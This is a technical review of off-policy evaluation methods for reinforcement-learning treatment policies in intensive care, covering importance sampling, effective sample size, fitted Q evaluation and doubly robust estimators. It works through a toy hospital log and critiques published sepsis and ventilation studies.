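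Per-decision weighting helps only when some rewards arrive before the last step. In the standard sepsis set-up, the only reward arrives at the last step, where the per-decision weight is the full product, so the ordinary per-decision estimate equals the ordinary estimate. *EHR-MPC* (2026) instead rewards each step by the fall in the SOFA score, which grades organ failure from 0 to 24. This makes the estimate steadier, but it then measures short-term improvement in organ function rather than survival.

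### Two meanings of effective sample size

Since most patients may have little or no weight, researchers report an effective sample size next to the estimate. They use the term for two different numbers. Gottesman and colleagues counted the patients whose weight was not zero. Most later papers use a formula:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size approximates the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. It equals the number of patients with non-zero weights when those weights are all equal, and is smaller otherwise. On the hospital log, the two numbers can differ by a factor of two.

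| Policy | Weight, mild | Weight, severe | Patients with non-zero weight | ESS by formula | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low dose for all | 1.11 | 5 | 760 | 529 | 14.0% |
| B: high dose for severe only | 1.11 | 1.25 | 880 | 878 | 12.0% |
| C: high dose for all | 10 | 1.25 | 240 | 121 | 12.0% |

All three estimates are correct, but the one for C is less reliable because it depends largely on the 80 mild patients who received the high dose, of whom four died. One more death among them would have raised the estimate from 12.0% to 13.0%, and C would have looked worse than the clinicians instead of better.

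The number of patients with non-zero weight can be badly misleading when a policy gives some probability to every treatment. Volkers and colleagues learned probabilistic policies for ventilator pressure from 7,281 patients in MIMIC-IV, and essentially all 1,457 test patients kept some weight. But for one policy with a high estimated value, two patients carried 46% and 25% of the total weight. Those two shares alone limit the effective sample size to at most 3.7. Researchers often gauge uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the estimate on many random resamples of the same patients. The bootstrap results for this policy looked reassuring, but when Volkers and colleagues removed the two patients, the spread widened and the lower bound dropped.

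They also repeated the procedure on 40 random splits of the data. The estimated values had a standard deviation of 53 on a scale from −100 to +100, and 47.5% of the learned policies did no better than clinicians. Earlier studies, including the AI Clinician study, had built many such models and put forward the one with the highest estimate. Volkers and colleagues object that neither the AI Clinician study nor a similar one on ventilation reported an effective sample size.

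The formula uses the weights but not the outcomes, so it is a rough guide to precision, and it cannot detect bias.

### What long stays do to the weights

With one decision per patient, 76% of the patients in the log match policy A and 88% match policy B. If each stay had 13 decisions that matched independently at the same rates, 2.8% of patients would match A throughout (0.76¹³) and 19% would match B throughout (0.88¹³).

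For A, the effective sample size falls even faster than the number of matching patients, because the patients who remain have very unequal weights. Suppose each patient's severity were drawn independently at each of the 13 steps, in the proportions found in the log. Out of 100,000 patients, about 2,800 would match A throughout, but they would give only about as much precision as 26 equally weighted patients. About 19,000 would match B, the policy closer to the clinicians, and they would give about as much precision as 18,400 equally weighted patients.

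In the real sepsis records that Gottesman and colleagues used as test data, only 25 patients had care that fully matched the policy and therefore had non-zero weights, so the effective sample size is at most 25. These patients stayed only about 15 hours on average, so an estimate based on them is also a poor guide to outcomes for patients who need days of treatment. A policy that follows clinicians' most common choices matches 167 patients, which is about the most that any policy with fixed recommendations could match on those records.

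Even short stays can leave a small effective sample. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drugs that prevent blood clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients, or about 94. Clinicians had given 58.9% of patients a pair of antiplatelet drugs and 1.7% a single one, so a policy that favours a rarer option produces very large weights. Rhee ruled out importance sampling and used fitted value models instead.

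Liang and colleagues also relied mainly on fitted models. Their sepsis data from MIMIC-III had 15,415 stays with an average of about 12 decisions each. They report an effective sample size of 5.8, which by their formula means fewer than six patients.

The loss of precision is clearest when the reward depends on survival. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) scored the same kinds of policy on MIMIC-IV under rewards that mixed survival with length of stay. For the policy the paper favoured, the confidence interval from weighted importance sampling was 0.015 wide when only length of stay counted and 0.62 wide when only survival counted. On survival alone, that policy's estimate was 0.913, while a policy trained to copy clinicians got 0.045, with an interval 0.82 wide. These intervals are too wide to rank the two policies.

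### Why "never treat" looked best

Gottesman and colleagues also compared their learned sepsis policy with the clinicians' policy, random treatment, and a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. According to the weighted per-decision estimator, never treating was the best of the four.

Under this policy, only patients who received neither treatment at any step have a nonzero weight. Clinicians leave a patient untreated throughout a sepsis stay mainly when the patient isn't very ill, so the estimate reflects the survival of people at low risk. Reweighting can correct for this only if the records include severely ill patients who went untreated, because it works by counting recorded patients more heavily. It could do so for policy A on the hospital log because some severe patients had received the low dose, and each counted for five.

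A small change to the log reproduces the artefact. Suppose clinicians had given the high dose to all 200 severe patients. Mortality under the clinicians would be 12.0%. Under policy A, only the 720 mild patients on the low dose keep a weight. Of these, 36 died, so the weighted estimate is 5.0%, while the policy's true mortality is still 14.0%. The estimate is too low because dividing by the sum of the weights gives the severe patients' share to the mild ones.

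The effective sample size in this altered log is 720, higher than the 529 in the original, even though the estimate is now wrong by nine percentage points. The average weight is a better warning sign, since it should be close to 1 when overlap holds. Here it is 0.8, because a fifth of the patients have no counterpart among those who matched. Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining the distribution of the weights.

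The ordinary version has this problem too, because it counts the missing patients as if each had a reward of zero. The effect depends on the scoring. On the +100/0 scale, they are all counted as deaths, so policy A would score 76 instead of its true 86. Where death has a negative score, zero is better than dying. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, scored survival of sepsis as +15 and death as −15. They point out that a policy that withheld treatment only from critical patients would get a misleadingly high value. Clinicians almost always treat such patients, so the weights of their trajectories tend towards zero, which removes most of the negative rewards from the estimate. For this reason, and because the clinicians' policy is unknown, they reported no off-policy estimates.

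### Estimating what clinicians would have done

Every weight has the clinicians' probability μ(a | s) in the denominator. In a randomised trial, the investigators know these probabilities because they set them. A hospital record shows only which treatment each patient got, so researchers fit a model that predicts treatment from the patient's state and use its probabilities in place of the real ones.

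Errors in this model distort the estimate. In the log, clinicians gave the low dose to 20% of severe patients. If the model estimated 10% instead, each of the 40 who received it would have a weight of 10 rather than 5, and the weighted estimate for policy A would rise from 14.0% to 20.0%. At 30%, the estimate would fall to 11.4%, and A would appear to save lives. The errors multiply over a long stay, so a model that made every probability one tenth too low would inflate the weight of a 13-step stay almost fourfold.

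The model of clinicians' choices needs to be well calibrated. When it gives a treatment a probability of 20%, clinicians should have chosen that treatment about 20% of the time. Pursuing accuracy instead can make the estimate worse. A model flexible enough to memorise the log would predict each recorded dose with certainty. All 760 matched patients would then have a weight of 1, and the weighted estimate would be 7.4%, the uncorrected figure that importance sampling was meant to fix.

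Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured how much calibration matters. They first used a simulated task, in which an agent moves around a map for 15 steps, so that they knew the true probability of each action. An average error of only 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could make the estimate of the policy's value wrong by more than 50%.

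They then tested the models on sepsis records with the usual 25 treatments. As a stand-in for the true probabilities, they used the treatments given to physiologically similar patients in held-out data. They compared each model's probabilities with these by total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The table gives the average distance at each level of organ failure.

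| SOFA score | Nearest neighbours | Neural network | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 5–9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 10–13 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 14–23 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The nearest-neighbour model, which looks up what clinicians did for the most similar patients, came closest to the benchmark throughout. This comparison favours it, though, because the benchmark was also built from similar patients. The other models did worst on the sickest patients, who are few and whose treatment matters most. The neural network was sometimes wrong with high confidence.

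A further test avoided this weakness. Raghu and colleagues divided the patients into two groups and treated the clinicians' choices in one group as the target policy, so they could calculate its value from the actual outcomes. They then estimated that value from the other group. With a random division, the mean squared error was 2.48 using nearest neighbours and 4.04 using the neural network. When they made the groups differ in how many patients received vasopressors, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65, respectively.

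Researchers have not settled on a model for estimating the clinicians' policy. Volkers and colleagues found that 53% of ventilator decisions kept the previous setting. Adding that setting to the patient's state raised the accuracy of their models from about 30% to about 60%. Two standard measures of calibration then favoured different models, and the researchers had to decide which measure to trust. Sun and Tang note that the field has no accepted standard for judging an estimate of the clinicians' policy. They used nearest neighbours in their evaluations because a neural network gave low effective sample sizes, but a larger effective sample size does not make the probabilities more accurate.

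### Softened policies and clipped weights

Researchers commonly use two methods to keep the weights from concentrating on a few patients. Both make the estimate less variable by changing the quantity being estimated.

Softening a policy replaces its fixed recommendation with a mixture of treatments. Sun and Tang give 90% of the probability to the recommended treatment and divide the other 10% according to how often clinicians are estimated to choose each treatment. On the log, softening policy A this way gives all 1,000 patients some weight, raises the formula's effective sample size from 529 to 581, and moves the estimated mortality from 14.0% to 13.8%. The new estimate is correct for the softened policy, which leaves one decision in ten to the clinicians, so it lies a tenth of the way from A's mortality to the clinicians'.

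The difference is trivial for a single decision but grows with the length of the stay. Over 13 decisions, the softened policy would leave at least one decision to the clinicians' habits in about three stays out of four. The reported value is then an estimate for a blend of the learned policy and current care. Gottesman and colleagues suggest that probabilistic policies may be useful in themselves, since a doctor might prefer to choose among several recommendations with different levels of confidence. In that case, developers should describe and propose the softened policy itself.

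Clipping sets a ceiling on the weights. If we cap them at 2 when evaluating policy A, the severe patients on the low dose count for 2 each instead of 5. The effective sample size rises from 529 to 738, but the weighted estimate falls from 14.0% to 9.1%, well below the clinicians' 12.4%. A lower cap brings the estimate closer to the uncorrected 7.4%. The direction of the bias depends on which patients rarely received the recommended treatment. For policy C these are the mild patients, and a cap of 5 raises its estimate from 12.0% to 16.7%. In both cases clipping increases the effective sample size but makes the estimate less accurate.

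The caps in use vary widely. Pei and colleagues keep each step's ratio between 1/20 and 20, so even a complete mismatch leaves some weight. *EHR-MPC* describes its cap of 10 as a limit on cumulative weights, but its formula applies the cap to each step's ratio, so the product could reach 10,000 after four steps. Sun and Tang cap the whole product at 1.438 to the power of the number of steps, or about 1,400 for a stay of 20 decisions. None of these values has a clinical meaning. Readers can judge a cap's effect only if the paper reports the estimate under several caps.

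Even with softening and clipping, Sun and Tang found that the estimated values of their candidate policies were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and declined as it grew. This may be partly because mortality in their cohort was 5.9%, so ten equally weighted patients would all survive, and produce a perfect score, more than half the time. A developer who picks the highest estimate will tend to pick a policy with hardly any evidence behind it. Sun and Tang therefore set a minimum effective sample size before choosing a policy, though they had to set the threshold by hand. For 4-hour steps, their chosen policy had an estimated value of 94.9, with an interval from 92.5 to 96.7, compared with 94.1 for the clinicians. Its effective sample size was 162, from a test set of roughly 2,750 stays.

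Another remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the clinicians during training. Volkers and colleagues tried one penalty for moving away from the clinicians' estimated probabilities and another for a low effective sample size. The policy could satisfy the second penalty without staying close to the clinicians. In one patient's record, a ratio of 0.05 at the first decision was offset by ratios near 1.9 at later ones, so the final weight was an ordinary 3.3 although the policy disagreed sharply with the clinicians. Nearly all the training patients counted equally under this penalty, but on new patients the effective sample size was only about a tenth of the test set. The first penalty carried over better, giving an effective sample size of about 40% of the test set at a moderate setting. The estimates were then steady enough to interpret, and the average gain over clinicians on new patients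 was about zero.

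## Fitted value models and doubly robust estimates

Importance sampling discards any patient whose care departed even once from a fixed policy. Other estimators use these patients by predicting outcomes instead of reweighting observed ones. Researchers fit a model of what happens to patients after each treatment, then use it to calculate the average outcome under the policy.

With one decision per patient, the model can be a simple table of death rates. The hospital log needs only four, one for each combination of severity and dose, to give the true mortality of 14.0% for policy A (low dose for all). In longer stays, the model also has to link early treatments to an outcome that comes many decisions later.

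### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which Le, Voloshin and Yue published in 2019, makes this link by repeated regression. It estimates Q^π(s, a), the average future reward after treatment a if later treatment follows the policy. Each recorded step supplies a state s, a treatment a, a reward r and a next state s′. Researchers set the initial guess Q̂₀ to zero everywhere. In round k they calculate a target for each recorded step,

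y = r + γ Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q̂_(k−1)(s′, a′)

and fit Q̂_k to predict y from s and a. The last step of a stay has no next state, so its target is just the reward. After enough rounds, they average over the starting states of the n patients:

V̂_FQE = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_a π(a | s_(i,0)) Q̂(s_(i,0), a)

The target policy enters both formulas through π. The regression learns from the treatments patients received, but its target values the next state using the treatments the policy would choose there. To evaluate clinicians, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) instead uses the treatment recorded at the next step.

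We can follow the rounds by adding an earlier day to the hospital log. Suppose all 1,000 patients look alike on admission, and on the first day clinicians give 500 the low dose and 500 the high dose. On the second day, 350 of the low-dose patients are mildly ill and 150 severely ill, compared with 450 and 50 of the high-dose patients. The second day is then the log we already have, with 800 mild and 200 severe patients. The policy we are evaluating gives the low dose on both days, and γ is 1.

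1. In round 1, the targets are just the rewards. The low dose on the second day gets a value of 95 for mild patients and 50 for severe ones. First-day treatments get 0, because no reward arrives that day.
2. In round 2, each patient's first-day target is 95 if the patient was mildly ill the next day and 50 if severely ill, whatever dose the patient then received. The first-day low dose gets 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 50 = 81.5, which means a mortality of 18.5%.

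Further rounds do not change the estimate. Importance sampling also gives 18.5%, but it uses only the 345 patients who had the low dose on both days. FQE uses first-day data from all 500 patients who started on the low dose and second-day data from all 760 who received it that day. For example, a patient who deteriorated after a low dose and then got a high one has zero weight in importance sampling, but still helps FQE estimate how often the first low dose leads to severe illness.

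This is why Liang and colleagues describe FQE as more stable when a policy differs greatly from clinicians' choices, and why Rhee could use it on the stroke registry, where almost no patients were left for importance sampling.

Each round carries a final outcome back by one decision, so a stay of 20 decisions needs 20 rounds. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), which studies children whose blood is oxygenated by a machine outside the body, uses only ten rounds. It also fits a separate model for each treatment, using only the steps at which clinicians gave it, so the model for a rarely used treatment depends on a handful of records. Pei and colleagues instead train three neural networks and average them. Each network produces a value for all 25 sepsis treatments in every state, including treatments that clinicians never gave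 to such patients.

### Simulating patients

Researchers can also predict outcomes by simulating whole stays. Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, did this for mechanical ventilation. They trained a network to predict a patient's condition four hours ahead from the current condition and ventilator settings. Each simulation starts from a real patient's first recorded state. The policy chooses the settings, the network generates the next state, and the two alternate until the end of the stay. The estimate is the average total reward over five simulated stays per patient:

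V̂_MB = average of Σ_t γᵗ r̂(ŝ_t, â_t)

The hats mark simulated states and treatments.

The network can be accurate over a single step. For example, its prediction of oxygen saturation was off by about one percentage point on average. But each simulated state becomes the input for the next prediction, so errors can build up over as many as 18 steps. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and Singh, 2018) reports this problem with simulated organ-failure scores, which followed the recorded trend in some patients but not in others, and became less accurate as the simulation went on.

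Weng and colleagues used four estimators to compare policies based on clinical notes, processed in two ways, with a policy based only on measurements. The reward counted improvements in oxygen saturation and penalised aggressive ventilator settings.

| Estimator | Gain, first method | Gain, second method |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.22 | 0.41 |
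| Weighted importance sampling | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Simulation | 0.73 | 0.75 |

All four estimates indicate that the notes helped, but for the first method the simulated gain is six times the FQE gain. According to the paper, simulation can give overly optimistic estimates when a policy leads patients into states with few records.

### Reading the value off the training function

The cheapest estimate comes from the function that the learning algorithm has already fitted. Q-learning, the basis of most of these policies, uses the target

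y = r + γ max_a′ Q̂(s′, a′)

where FQE has an average over the policy's choices. The learned policy recommends the treatment with the highest Q̂ in each state. Averaging that highest value over patients' starting states gives a number that looks like the policy's value.

Q-learning's estimate of its own policy's value is usually too high, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate. Suppose 25 treatments all have a true survival rate of 80% in some group of patients, and the records contain 20 patients on each. The highest recorded survival rate would be about 95% on average. Q-learning takes such a maximum at every step and carries the excess back into its estimates for earlier decisions. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEN*, a study of tube feeding in intensive care, note that the problem is worse for treatments with little support in the data. They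 trained their policy with conservative Q-learning, which penalizes high value estimates for such treatments.

FQE takes no maximum, but its estimates can still be somewhat optimistic. A policy learned from a set of records favours treatments that did well there by chance. If researchers fit FQE to the same records, those chance results raise the estimate. Pei and colleagues kept their evaluation models separate from the model that chose treatments, but fitted both to the same 4,043 training patients. Fitting the evaluation models to other patients would avoid this bias.

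### The doubly robust estimator

An outcome model can be wrong for other reasons, such as omitting an important variable. The doubly robust estimator uses importance weights to correct it. Let Q̂ be any outcome model, and let V̂(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q̂(s, a) be its prediction for the policy in state s. With one decision per patient, the model's error is the average of r − Q̂(s, a) among patients treated according to the policy. No such group exists in the records, but importance weights can estimate its average from the patients whom clinicians treated:

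V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ V̂(sᵢ) + wᵢ (rᵢ − Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

An outcome model that ignores severity, fitted to the hospital log, predicts 7.4% mortality for policy A, which is the uncorrected rate among the low-dose patients. That is about 74 deaths per 1,000 patients. The model predicts 53 deaths among the 720 mild patients on the low dose, but only 36 died. Each of these patients has a weight of 1.11, so the correction subtracts about 19 deaths. The model predicts 3 deaths among the 40 severe patients on the low dose, but 20 died. Each of these patients has a weight of 5, so the correction adds about 85 deaths. The corrected total is 74 − 19 + 85 = 140 deaths per 1,000, or 14.0%.

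The estimator also works when the outcome model is right but the weights are wrong. Suppose the estimated probability that clinicians give severe patients the low dose is 10% when it is really 20%, which doubles those patients' weights. The model predicts the average outcome correctly in each group, so the differences between predicted and actual deaths add up to zero in each group, and doubling the weights doesn't change that.

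| Estimated mortality, policy A | Correct weights | Severe patients' weights doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model with severity | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Outcome model without severity | 14.0% | 22.5% |

The estimate is "doubly" robust because it approaches the truth if either the outcome model or the model of clinicians' choices is right. If both are wrong, it can be worse than the outcome model alone. Here the doubly robust estimate is 22.5% and the outcome model's is 7.4%, while the true value is 14.0%. Both models can also be wrong for the same reason. If the hospital had not recorded severity, neither model could include it, and the estimator would return 7.4%.

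For longer stays, the derivation uses a sum that collapses. For a patient treated according to the policy, the terms γᵗ [ r_t + γV̂(s_(t+1)) − V̂(s_t) ] add up to the patient's total reward minus V̂(s₀), since V̂ is zero after the last step. Taking averages gives

V(π) = E[ V̂(s₀) ] + E_π[ Σ_t γᵗ ( r_t + γV̂(s_(t+1)) − V̂(s_t) ) ]

When the policy chooses the treatments, V̂(s_t) is the average of Q̂(s_t, a_t), so we can replace one with the other. Per-decision importance weights then turn the average over the policy's patients into an average over recorded ones:

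V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ { V̂(s_(i,0)) + Σ_t γᵗ w_(i,t) [ r_(i,t) + γV̂(s_(i,t+1)) − Q̂(s_(i,t), a_(i,t)) ] }

Each square bracket compares the model's prediction at one step with the reward and the prediction one step later. A weighted version rescales the weights in the same way as weighted importance sampling.

The correction still depends on the weights, which limit its precision. In their sepsis study, Pei and colleagues used a language model to propose treatments and a separate value model to choose among them. They report FQE and the weighted doubly robust estimate for 500 test patients, on a scale where a policy's value must lie between −1 and 1. The comparison policies include one modeled on the AI Clinician and learned with neural networks.

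| Policy | FQE | Doubly robust | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | 0.395 | −1.498 | 1.0 |
| Clinicians | 0.567 | 0.667 | 500 |
| AI Clinician type | 0.646 | −0.517 | 1.0 |
| Language model with value model | 0.685 | 0.881 | 1.9 |

The score for random treatment is impossible, and only one of the two estimators puts the AI Clinician type above clinicians. The headline result is 0.881, with an interval from 0.762 to 0.968, but one patient carries two thirds of the weight behind the correction. The doubly robust estimate starts from the FQE predictions and corrects them with only one or two patients' outcomes. This makes for a weak case here for the argument by Pei and colleagues that agreement between the two estimators is more informative than either alone because the two fail in different ways.

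A second test, on 571 patients in Beijing, blended each policy with a model of local clinicians' choices until the weights were spread over more patients. The estimated advantage over clinicians was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, down from 0.214 in the first test. The tests also differed in other ways, including the patients and the range of treatments, but the estimate with better support shows no clear gain.

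### Treatments that clinicians never gave

Outcome models need overlap as much as importance weights do, but its absence is harder to notice. In the altered log, clinicians gave all 200 severe patients the high dose. Mortality was 5% for mild patients on either dose and 40% for severe patients on the high dose. A regression that adds an effect of severity to an effect of dose fits these figures perfectly. Its estimated dose effect is zero, so it predicts 40% mortality for severe patients on the low dose, when the true rate is 50%. Policy A's estimated mortality is then 12.0%, the same as the clinicians', instead of 14.0%.

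The doubly robust correction cannot fix this because it compares predictions with outcomes only among patients on the low dose. Those patients all have mild illness, and the predictions for them have no error.

Extrapolation of this kind probably explains why the sepsis policies in Gottesman and colleagues' experiments recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. These patients often died despite aggressive treatment, so the treatments that clinicians usually gave them had low estimated values. Hardly any of them went untreated, so the data contained few deaths that would lower the estimate for withholding treatment, and the algorithm chose it.

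An outcome model built from the training records gave the learned policy a value of about 70. On the same discounted scale, clinicians score about 30 and a policy that prevented every death would score about 50. To reach 70, it would also have to cut the average stay from 13 steps to about seven.

Their weighted doubly robust estimate was more realistic but still somewhat optimistic. Across 50 random splits of the data, it was higher for the learned policy than for the clinicians, with a fairly narrow spread. Weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no outcome model, gave a wider spread, and the apparent advantage disappeared. On average, only 25 test patients matched the policy throughout, so the weights could do little to correct the model.

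A fitted model can also wrongly give every policy nearly the same value. Raghu, Komorowski and Singh applied a fitted value estimator to five sepsis policies: a learned policy, the clinicians' policy, and three blends that used one or the other depending on severity. The estimates for all five fell between 9.33 and 9.36, while those from weighted importance sampling ranged from 7.63 to 12.1. A model that predicts outcomes mainly from severity would give this result, since all five policies start with the same patients.

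Some researchers limit extrapolation by choosing only among policies whose treatment choices resemble those in the records. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* measures this resemblance with a network trained on recorded state-treatment pairs. It keeps the top 10% of candidate policies on this measure and picks the one with the highest FQE value. This should exclude the most unrealistic estimates, but a policy that resembles the records overall could still recommend unprecedented treatment for the few sickest patients.

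### Turning values into mortality

An estimated value of 9.48 is hard for a doctor to interpret, so researchers often convert values into death rates. Tan and colleagues did this for 11,378 patients on tube feeding in MIMIC-IV. They first estimated a Q function for the treatments that clinicians gave, much as in FQE of the clinicians' policy. They then grouped patients in the test set by the average Q value of their stays and calculated each group's mortality, which gave a curve on which mortality falls as estimated value rises. Finally, they estimated each policy's value with a doubly robust method and read the mortality off the curve.

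| Policy | Estimated value | Mortality from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Random feeding | 5.73 | 28.7% |
| Guideline-based rules | 7.52 | 25.2% |
| Clinicians | 8.11 | 22.8% |
| Learned policy | 9.48 | 18.8% |

Tan and colleagues check their 22.8% mortality estimate for clinicians against the 22.5% of test patients who died. The figures are close, but both concern the care that the researchers used to build the curve. No patients received the learned policy or random feeding, so nobody can check the estimates for those two policies.

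The curve mostly describes differences between patients, since those with high estimated values are largely the less ill, who die less often. Using it to estimate mortality under a new policy assumes that a gain in value from better treatment lowers mortality as much as the same gain from being less ill. It also assumes that the new policy's value is right. If the outcome model overrates a treatment that the policy recommends but clinicians never gave, the error lowers the estimated mortality.

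Rewards for anything besides survival can also distort estimated mortality. Tan and colleagues gave 15 points for survival, subtracted 15 for death, and added smaller rewards for keeping glucose, phosphate and sodium near their targets. A policy that improved only those laboratory results would have a higher estimated value, and so a lower mortality on the curve, even if just as many patients died. When they trained a policy on survival alone, its estimated mortality was 22.1%, barely below the clinicians' figure. The extra rewards may have helped the algorithm find a better policy, or the conversion from value to mortality may have turned better laboratory results into fewer estimated deaths.

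Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a similar conversion in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*. For 21,595 eICU patients, they estimated a mortality of 12.1% under their learned policy and 14.3% under physicians. However, they report a recorded mortality of 18.2% for the same patients. They do not explain why this differs from their estimate for physicians, and the difference is larger than the estimated benefit of the learned policy. They also estimated that choosing ventilator settings at random would keep oxygen saturation and blood pressure on target more often than physicians did, which is hard to believe.

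Their results table lists these estimates under the heading "Observed mortality", although nobody observed patients on the learned policy. For 5,105 patients in MIMIC-IV, it reports an estimated mortality of 29.1% with a 95% interval from 29.09% to 29.11%. Even a mortality rate calculated directly from deaths among that many patients would have a 95% interval about 2.5 percentage points wide.

### What a narrow interval leaves out

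FQE often comes with narrow confidence intervals. Pei and colleagues computed theirs by resampling the test patients 500 times while keeping the fitted models fixed. Such intervals reflect which patients happened to be in the test set, but not error in the models or how much the estimate would change if the models were fitted again.

Researchers can calculate the value of the clinicians' policy directly from recorded outcomes, which shows how large the error left out of the interval can be. Pei and colleagues' FQE estimate for clinicians is 0.567, with an interval from 0.553 to 0.581. But 15.2% of test patients died, which under the paper's scoring implies an average of about 0.64, well above the interval.

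In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) learned a daily dosing policy for glucocorticoids, steroid drugs that reduce inflammation, from 3,070 patients in MIMIC-IV. FQE estimated the learned policy's value at 1.94 (95% interval 1.91 to 1.96) and the clinicians' at 1.84 (1.82 to 1.87). The intervals don't overlap, and the paper presents this as evidence that the learned policy performs better.

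However, survival scored +1 and death −1, and 38.6% of the patients died, so the recorded outcomes average about 0.23. The researchers also tried a reward that added up to 0.15 per day for improvements in organ function and blood sugar. Each patient contributed at most seven days, so this could add at most 1.05, raising the average to no more than 1.28. Neither reward can produce an average as high as the 1.84 reported for clinicians.

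| Study | Clinicians' value, fitted | Clinicians' value, from records | Estimated gain of learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues, sepsis | 9.36 | 9.90 | none |
| Pei and colleagues, sepsis | 0.567 | about 0.64 | 0.118 |
| Zhang and colleagues, glucocorticoids | 1.84 | at most 1.28 | 0.10 |

In the glucocorticoid study, the error in the estimated value of the clinicians' policy is at least five times the estimated gain. Some of this error may cancel when researchers subtract one estimate from another. FQE could also rank policies correctly even if its values are off, which researchers can test in simulators. But FQE fits a separate model for each policy, and its errors are likely to be larger for the policy whose treatments are rarer in the records.

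Zhang and colleagues' choice of patients makes such errors likely. They excluded everyone with no record of receiving glucocorticoids, yet the learned policy gives these drugs less often than clinicians did. On the first day in intensive care, it would treat 21.5% of the 372 eICU test patients, whereas clinicians treated 46.5%. The study includes no patients who went without glucocorticoids altogether, so the model has to infer the outcome of never treating someone from untreated days in the stays of patients who did receive the drugs.

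## Comparing deaths by how closely care matched the recommendation

A simpler way to evaluate a policy is to sort past patients by how closely their care matched its advice. If the patients whose care matched more closely died less often than the others, researchers conclude that the policy is better than usual care. This comparison can be shown in a single graph, and it seems to need neither an estimate of clinicians' habits, as importance sampling does, nor an estimate of how patients respond to treatment, as fitted models do. It was one of the two main supports for the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy whose design many later studies copied.

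### The AI Clinician study

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues learned a policy from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive care units in the eICU Research Institute database (eRI), the larger database from which the public eICU data are drawn. In MIMIC-III, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days. In eRI, which doesn't record deaths after discharge, 16.4% died in hospital. The researchers excluded patients from whom staff appeared to have withdrawn treatment, because those decisions no longer aimed at survival.

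They sorted the patients' 4-hourly readings into 750 groups and counted how often patients moved from one group to another after each combination of fluid and vasopressor doses. They ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times. From the counts, they calculated which treatment had the highest expected reward in each group, scoring survival as +100 and death as −100.

Each random 80% of the MIMIC-III patients produced different groups and so a different policy. The researchers built 500 policies this way, estimated the value of each by weighted importance sampling on the remaining 20%, and kept the one with the highest 95% lower confidence bound. To avoid weights of zero, they evaluated a softened version that gives the recommended treatment 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining 24 treatments. Softening barely increases the number of patients who influence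 the estimate, because if clinicians were equally likely to give two treatments, a step that matches the recommendation still gets about 2,400 times the weight of one that doesn't.

For the eRI patients, the median estimate was 84.5 for the policy (interquartile range 84.3 to 87.7) and 56.9 for clinicians (54.7 to 58.8). On this scale, 84.5 implies a mortality of at most about 8%, half of what the hospitals recorded. According to the paper, every attempt in the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed. An estimate that different doses of two existing treatments would halve mortality therefore needs strong support.

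On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients received very close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and very close to the recommended fluid volume 36% of the time. The researchers averaged the gap between the given and recommended doses for each patient and plotted mortality against this average. Mortality was lowest near a gap of zero and rose as patients received more or less than the policy advised. Graphs of this kind are called U-curves.

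The vasopressor match rate is less impressive than it looks. Clinicians gave a vasopressor 17% of the time, and the policy recommended one 30% of the time. If the two had chosen independently, both would have chosen none 58% of the time (0.83 × 0.70), which equals the reported match rate. When the doses differed, clinicians gave less than the policy recommended three times out of four, which was about 31% of all steps. So nearly every time the policy recommended a vasopressor, the patient got a smaller dose or none. Most of the matching steps must therefore have been ones where the clinician gave no vasopressor and the policy recommended none, and patients who go without vasopressors are generally less ill.

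### The argument, premise by premise

Newer studies use the same comparison. *Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care* studied two ways of supporting breathing without a tube in the windpipe. It grouped patients by whether they first received the one a model recommended for them. In one comparison, 19.3% of matched patients later needed a tube, against 27.1% of unmatched patients.

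To get from figures like these to the conclusion that the policy would save lives takes three premises:

1. Patients whose care matched the policy died less often than the others.
2. Apart from treatment, the two groups were equally likely to die.
3. Following the policy would help the unmatched patients as much as it helped the matched ones.

The records can establish the first premise directly. On the invented hospital log, it holds for policies A and B but not for C.

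| Policy | Mortality, matched | Mortality, unmatched | True mortality if everyone followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: low dose for all | 7.4% | 28.3% | 14.0% |
| B: high dose for severe only | 11.4% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
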